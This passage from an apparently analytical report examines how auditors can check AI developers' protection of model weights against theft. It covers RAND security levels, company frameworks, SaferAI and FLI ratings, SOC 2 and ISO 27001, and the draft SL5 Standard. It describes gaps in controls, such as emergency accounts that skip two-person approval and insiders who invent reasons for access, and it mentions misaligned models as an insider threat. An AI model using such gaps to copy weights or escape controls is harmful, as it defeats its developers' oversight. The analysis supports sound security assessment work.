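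In METR's excerpts, G42 maps four security levels to its capability thresholds but names no additional attacker for the fourth. Level 2 should make theft by organized criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups "highly unlikely". Level 3 should resist concerted attempts supported by state programs. Level 4 has the same stated goal as level 3, although G42 describes it as "maximum safeguards" and it may involve much stronger controls.

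### Strong controls behind an empty row

The missing promises are weak evidence of poor security, as Amazon's case shows. According to METR's December 2025 excerpts, the servers on which Amazon trains and runs its models have "confidential computing properties natively across the fleet". RAND lists confidential computing only at SL4. Amazon also encrypts intermediate copies of its models, and staff can reach them only if they belong to a specific permission group and log in with a hardware security token. The criminal group might find Amazon's weights harder to steal than those of a developer that has promised to stop it.

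Amazon also mentions "local, temporary copies of model data" that staff use for experiments and that remain encrypted. If these include weights on employees' own computers, Amazon falls short of a measure that RAND lists at SL2, which is to keep weights only on servers. But they could equally be copies of other data, or copies on another machine in the data center. The bribed employee might therefore only need to carry a laptop out of the building, or might have to get past some of the strongest protections in RAND's report.

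## What an outside assessor can check

Amazon's framework doesn't make clear whether the company's "local, temporary copies" include model weights, but an assessor with access to the company's systems could probably find out quickly. Other questions about weight security are harder to settle. An assessor needs a claim that could turn out to be false, and the kind of claim available depends on how a framework describes security.

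| Description | Claim to test | Evidence | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded scale, such as RAND's SL3 | The defenses would probably stop any attacker in the matching class | A map of every route to the weights; simulated attacks by teams with that class's people, time and money | Such teams regularly copy the weights, or a known route has no defense |
| Threat-actor goal | The named attackers would fail | The same kind of attacks, once someone has put numbers on the attackers | A team that fits the description copies the weights |
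| Access-control commitment | Only certain people can reach the weights, and only in the stated way | Account lists, permission settings and access logs | Someone else has access, or a route skips the stated steps |
| List of controls or certificates | Each control exists and worked throughout the period | Settings, records and samples of past activity | A control is missing, switched off or often skipped |

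An assessor can check a promise about access or a list of controls just by establishing facts about the company's own systems. Checking whether the company meets a security level or a goal of resisting certain threat actors requires the assessor to judge whether an attack would succeed.

When a framework's goal is to stop a certain type of attacker, the assessor also has to decide how strong that attacker is. Microsoft aims to stop "most cybercrime groups", but a team hired to imitate one might have three members or thirty. RAND's figures for OC3 and the nearly identical ones in the EU Code remove most of this guesswork.

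### Testing two-person approval

If a developer commits to having a second person approve any access to its weights, as Anthropic does, that commitment covers every way of reaching them. An assessor would ask for a list of every account, command and program that can read or move the weights, then try each one with a single login. Engineers often keep an emergency account for repairs at night. If that account can read the weights without a second approval, the developer has broken its commitment, even if nobody has misused the account.

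When certification requires approval for access to model weights, an auditor typically checks a sample of past requests. The auditor might pick 40 from the last six months and check that each has a reason, a second approver and an expiry time. A missing approval would be reported as an exception. However, the sample includes only requests made through the approval system, so it can't reveal a copy that someone made by bypassing that system. A better test is to compare the approvals with the storage system's record of who read the weights, and treat any read without a matching approval as a failure.

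Neither test shows whether the approvers pay attention. If most approvals arrive within five seconds of the request, the control may be working as designed but adding very little protection.

If a developer aims to protect its weights from attackers including bribed employees, the assessor could give a tester an ordinary researcher's login and have them try to steal a dummy weight file. The tester might invent a convincing reason for access, get a colleague's approval and copy the file. The developer would then have missed its goal even though two-person approval worked as described. To stop this theft, it would need another control, such as a limit on outgoing data or an interface that never exposes the file.

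SL3 covers this employee and also an outside team of ten, which might try to take over two accounts at once. RAND says only that SL3 should "probably" stop them, so one failed attack proves little. If the defenses had a 50 percent chance of stopping each team, five independent teams would all fail about 3 percent of the time. Five failed attacks would therefore be fairly good evidence that the defenses would probably stop OC3 attackers, provided the teams were as capable.

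At RAND's maximum budget for OC3, five simulated attacks would cost $5 million, which a frontier developer can afford. Five OC4 attacks would cost up to $50 million, and a hired team would still lack a state's legal protection and intercepted communications. Five OC5 attacks could cost $5 billion. Simulated attacks can therefore support a claim of SL3 quite well, but they are much weaker evidence for SL4 and hardly practical for SL5.

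### Ratings based on documents

Published ratings of safety frameworks rely on much less access than this. The most detailed, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. It scores twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and how it governs its own decisions, with equal weight on each of these four areas. A framework can score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

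Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score that any developer achieved on each criterion, which gave 54 percent. A developer with the median score could thus triple it by adopting commitments its peers had already made. This is a good answer to a company that calls stronger commitments impractical. It doesn't show that the combined framework would protect weights well, because the scores measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works.

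The study gives each framework one score for its statement of how secure a model must be and another for the measures it lists. Some developers did far better on one than the other. Meta scored 75 percent for the statement and 10 percent for the measures, while OpenAI scored 10 and 40 percent. Amazon had the best score for measures, 74 percent, thanks to nearly three pages of detail that include specific encryption standards. However, it gave no stated answer to any of the three theft scenarios.

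Google DeepMind was one of only two developers to score above zero for a quantitative security threshold, receiving 50 percent because it ties RAND levels to its capability thresholds. G42 scored highest for describing the security it requires in words, with 90 percent, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Meta's 75 percent also needs some care, because they gave credit for limiting access at the critical rating to "a small number of experts", an access-control commitment that doesn't indicate which thieves it would stop.

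The frameworks scored lowest on proof that the developers' security measures are sufficient. Amazon scored 50 percent because it uses formal methods (mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified) to check some of its measures, but eight of the twelve developers scored 10 percent or less. No developer scored above 25 percent on outside verification that the measures are sufficient.

The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and Meta's earlier framework. Both developers have since replaced those texts, so the scores are not assessments of the current versions.

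The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) covers more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using public evidence on 37 indicators and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the nine.

Readers can learn almost nothing from these grades about how hard a company's weights are to steal. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it. It looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, but a company could test thoroughly whether its model can carry out cyberattacks and still protect the weights poorly. The institute also has to assume that official statements are true. Its evidence ends on June 3, 2026, and the only xAI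 framework the institute lists is from August 2025, so the reviewers do not seem to have graded either of xAI's later texts on weight security.

The two ratings also rank the developers differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the index puts DeepMind well ahead. This is probably mainly because SaferAI scored only the commitments in the frameworks, while the index also covers research, testing and other conduct.

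### What ISO 27001 and SOC 2 attest

A company that wants ISO 27001 certification decides which offices, systems and teams to include, assesses its own risks and chooses controls to deal with them. It has to compare its choices with a reference list in the standard and justify what it leaves out. An outside certification body then gets access to the company to check that it runs this process properly. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter check each year.

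A SOC 2 report follows rules from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The company describes the system it wants an accounting firm to examine. The examination always covers security, and the company can add other categories, such as confidentiality or privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, and lists any cases where they did not. Companies usually share the report with customers under a confidentiality agreement.

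In both cases, the company largely sets the scope. A certificate might cover the servers that handle customer requests but leave out the research cluster where engineers train the next model. OpenAI and xAI both cite SOC 2 Type II. A reader would need the system description in each report to know whether the auditor examined the machines that hold the weights.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, which sells security assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for assessors. Her warning is still credible because it also applies to the kind of report her firm sells.

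The auditor compares the company's controls with the standard's criteria, so even a certificate with the right scope doesn't show that the company could resist a particular attacker. If two-person approval worked in every sampled request, the control passes, and the auditor doesn't have to ask whether ten professionals with a million dollars could take over two accounts.

According to Desai, the AICPA and an organization called AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination together with a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Frequent testing is better than a yearly review of records, but these tests examine how an agent behaves. To check whether someone could steal the agent's weights, a developer would need a similar program that tests how it stores and handles them.

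### How much access outsiders get

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic commissioned an outside review about once a year to check whether it had followed the policy. Stelling and colleagues quote the review's scope as "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written the required report on its ASL-3 controls without testing whether anyone could get around two-person approval. Anthropic also expected audits of its security to include independent validation of its threat modeling and risk assessment. Such validation would be far more useful for judging how well the weights were protected, but Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic had not clearly made these audits mandatory.

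For models that automate AI research, Anthropic's current policy includes outside review of its Risk Reports. A reviewer who sees more than the public version could question Anthropic's most important arguments about theft, such as why it considers the public release of stolen weights unlikely. But reviewing a written argument does not test the defenses the way an attempt to steal the weights would.

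OpenAI promises outside security audits for models at its High threshold, along with penetration tests and simulated attacks. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI gives no such detail for Critical models, which now include Astra. The company also doesn't commit to an audit of whether it follows its framework as a whole. The four research organizations it has invited will look at alignment and monitoring, so they may not examine how the weights are stored.

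Google DeepMind promises penetration tests and other assessments of its security. The value of a penetration test depends on who carries it out, how long they have and where they start. A two-week test from outside the network provides little evidence about whether the security would stop a patient criminal group, and no evidence about whether it would stop a bribed employee. DeepMind's examples for level 2+ include test attacks that imitate well-resourced adversaries. If DeepMind published the result of one of these tests, along with the team's size and how long it had, readers would learn more than they do from the level itself.

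A developer can also withhold a bad result. None of the twelve developers in SaferAI's study commits to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and all scored 0 percent on this criterion.

The White House accord of September 2026 promises more outside assessment. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

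- controls inside the company, including monitoring of what models can do and whether they access systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent board committee that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Business Standard's description of these layers does not specifically mention the theft of weights, so an auditor who examined only how a company contains its models might satisfy the accord. The accord does not set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

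Desai's main objection is that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what makes an assessor independent. A company could hire the same firm to design its controls and then assess them. Two companies could also meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Unlike the accord, Illinois's audit requirement will be binding when it starts in 2028.

### The SL5 Standard

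Auditors could check a RAND level more easily if it were translated into specific controls. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* attempts this for SL5, the highest level. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The task force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

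The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls that auditors already know. It adds SL5 requirements to the text of controls from the catalog. For example, the dual authorization control requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organization choose which ones. The task force adds that the organization should emphasize operations on protected models and their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian from the most strictly vetted of five staff groups. The system must also enforce the rule technically, for instance by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone.

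An auditor can test most of this by checking the approvers' vetting records and trying to complete an operation with only half of the secret. But the developer still writes the list of operations that need approval. If it leaves out the command that makes backup copies, it could comply with the list and still leave the weights exposed.

Other requirements in the draft are even more concrete. The weights must sit in isolated "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and signed code may run and nobody may write code interactively. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to stop a theft even if other measures fail, and any larger transfer between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. Two authorized people must be in the protected areas at all times. For facilities, the draft borrows from US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, including an alarm response within 5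 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material.

The draft is still far from a certification scheme. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and hardware, and leaves most other controls to later versions. It contains no measures specifically against misaligned models, although it counts them as a kind of insider threat. The task force is unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can adequately secure long-distance connections between sites against a state attacker.

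The developer decides which models need SL5 protection, so it could comply by designating none. Its own chief security officer or site security manager also accredits its facilities. Internal accreditation may help a company prepare, but outsiders would need an independent accreditor before they could rely on the result.

No equivalent draft covers SL2, SL3 or SL4, the levels that Google DeepMind's recommendations use. The lack of one for SL3 is unfortunate, because simulated attacks and an audit of controls could support each other best at that level. NIST is developing its own SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems and was collecting comments on an outline in early 2026, but these overlays are for AI systems in general and may not correspond to any RAND level.

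### Levels for know-how

A developer can protect its weights well and still lose the methods that produced them. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND proposed five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. Each level corresponds to one of RAND's five classes of attacker, as do the levels for weights. The team identified 44 attack vectors for insights, compared with 38 for weights.

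The main defense is to compartmentalize knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary company security. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separate network segments and controls on insiders. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, which would change how researchers do their jobs.

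These levels would be harder for an assessor to check than the levels for weights. A developer can list every copy of a weight file, but it can't record every conversation in which an engineer explains an idea. The assessor can check who had access to which documents and whether one team could see another's work, but would have to infer the rest. RAND also lets each organization decide which insights deserve protection. A developer that claims "SL3" for its weights therefore makes no claim about its research secrets, and an assessor should ask about both.

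### The case for graded levels

A shared scale lets regulators and customers compare developers without the judgment calls that the theft scenarios required. Anyone could also see a developer move down the scale, for example from SL3 to SL2.

A security level is also a claim that evidence can count against. If a developer says its defenses would "probably" stop criminal groups, one theft by such a group would be strong evidence against the claim, though it would not strictly disprove it. The claim can no longer be tested this way if the developer adds enough exceptions, as Google DeepMind does by allowing itself to decide that other security measures are adequate.

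The most serious objection is that no accredited test exists. RAND never set a pass mark, and nobody licenses assessors to award SL3, so a company that claims the level is assessing itself. Supporters can reply that a standard has to exist before anyone can build a test for it, and that hired teams can already imitate an OC3 attacker. This is a good reply for SL3 and below. At SL4 and SL5, an assessor would have to rely mainly on auditing controls and on expert judgment, unless government agencies agreed to carry out the attacks. Until they do, a developer that claims either level should state that nobody has tested the claim against a realistic attacker.

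Critics can also object that one label may cover very different controls. One company at SL3 might rely on an interface that makes copying nearly impossible, and another on vetting its staff and watching for unusual activity. A level that describes a goal is partly meant to allow this, since the goal is a degree of protection and not a particular set of controls. The difference matters more when conditions change, because better AI hacking tools might defeat one company's approach before the other's. A developer could address this by giving its assessor a list of the benchmark measures it has replaced, with reasons, much as signatories of the EU Code must justify substitutions to the AI Office.

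Publishing a level might also help attackers. A criminal group that reads "SL2" learns that the weights may be within its reach, and a detailed account of the gaps would help it more. Confidential reporting can solve much of this problem. The developer would show an auditor all the evidence, and the auditor would publish only the level, the date, the systems covered and whether the developer met its goal. If the developer failed, the auditor could give it a fixed time to repair the weakness before publishing. The level alone would also be less useful to an attacker than the descriptions of bandwidth limits and approval rules that Anthropic already publishes.

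Confidential reporting requires the public to trust the auditor. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can suppress the findings, secrecy will hide failures from the public as well as from thieves. Desai's conditions are therefore especially important: assessors should disclose commercial ties, use defined criteria, submit to independent quality review and be free to report bad news. As a further safeguard, the auditor could send the full report directly to a regulator.

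The last objection is that levels encourage box-ticking, with security teams working through RAND's benchmark and losing sight of the goal. This is a real danger, but certificates and lists of controls have the same problem, and they often lack a stated goal that would make the mistake easier to notice. An assessor can reduce the danger by starting from the attacker's aim. To check two-person approval, for example, the assessor would first ask a tester to get the file out of the building by any route, and then check whether the approval forms are in order.
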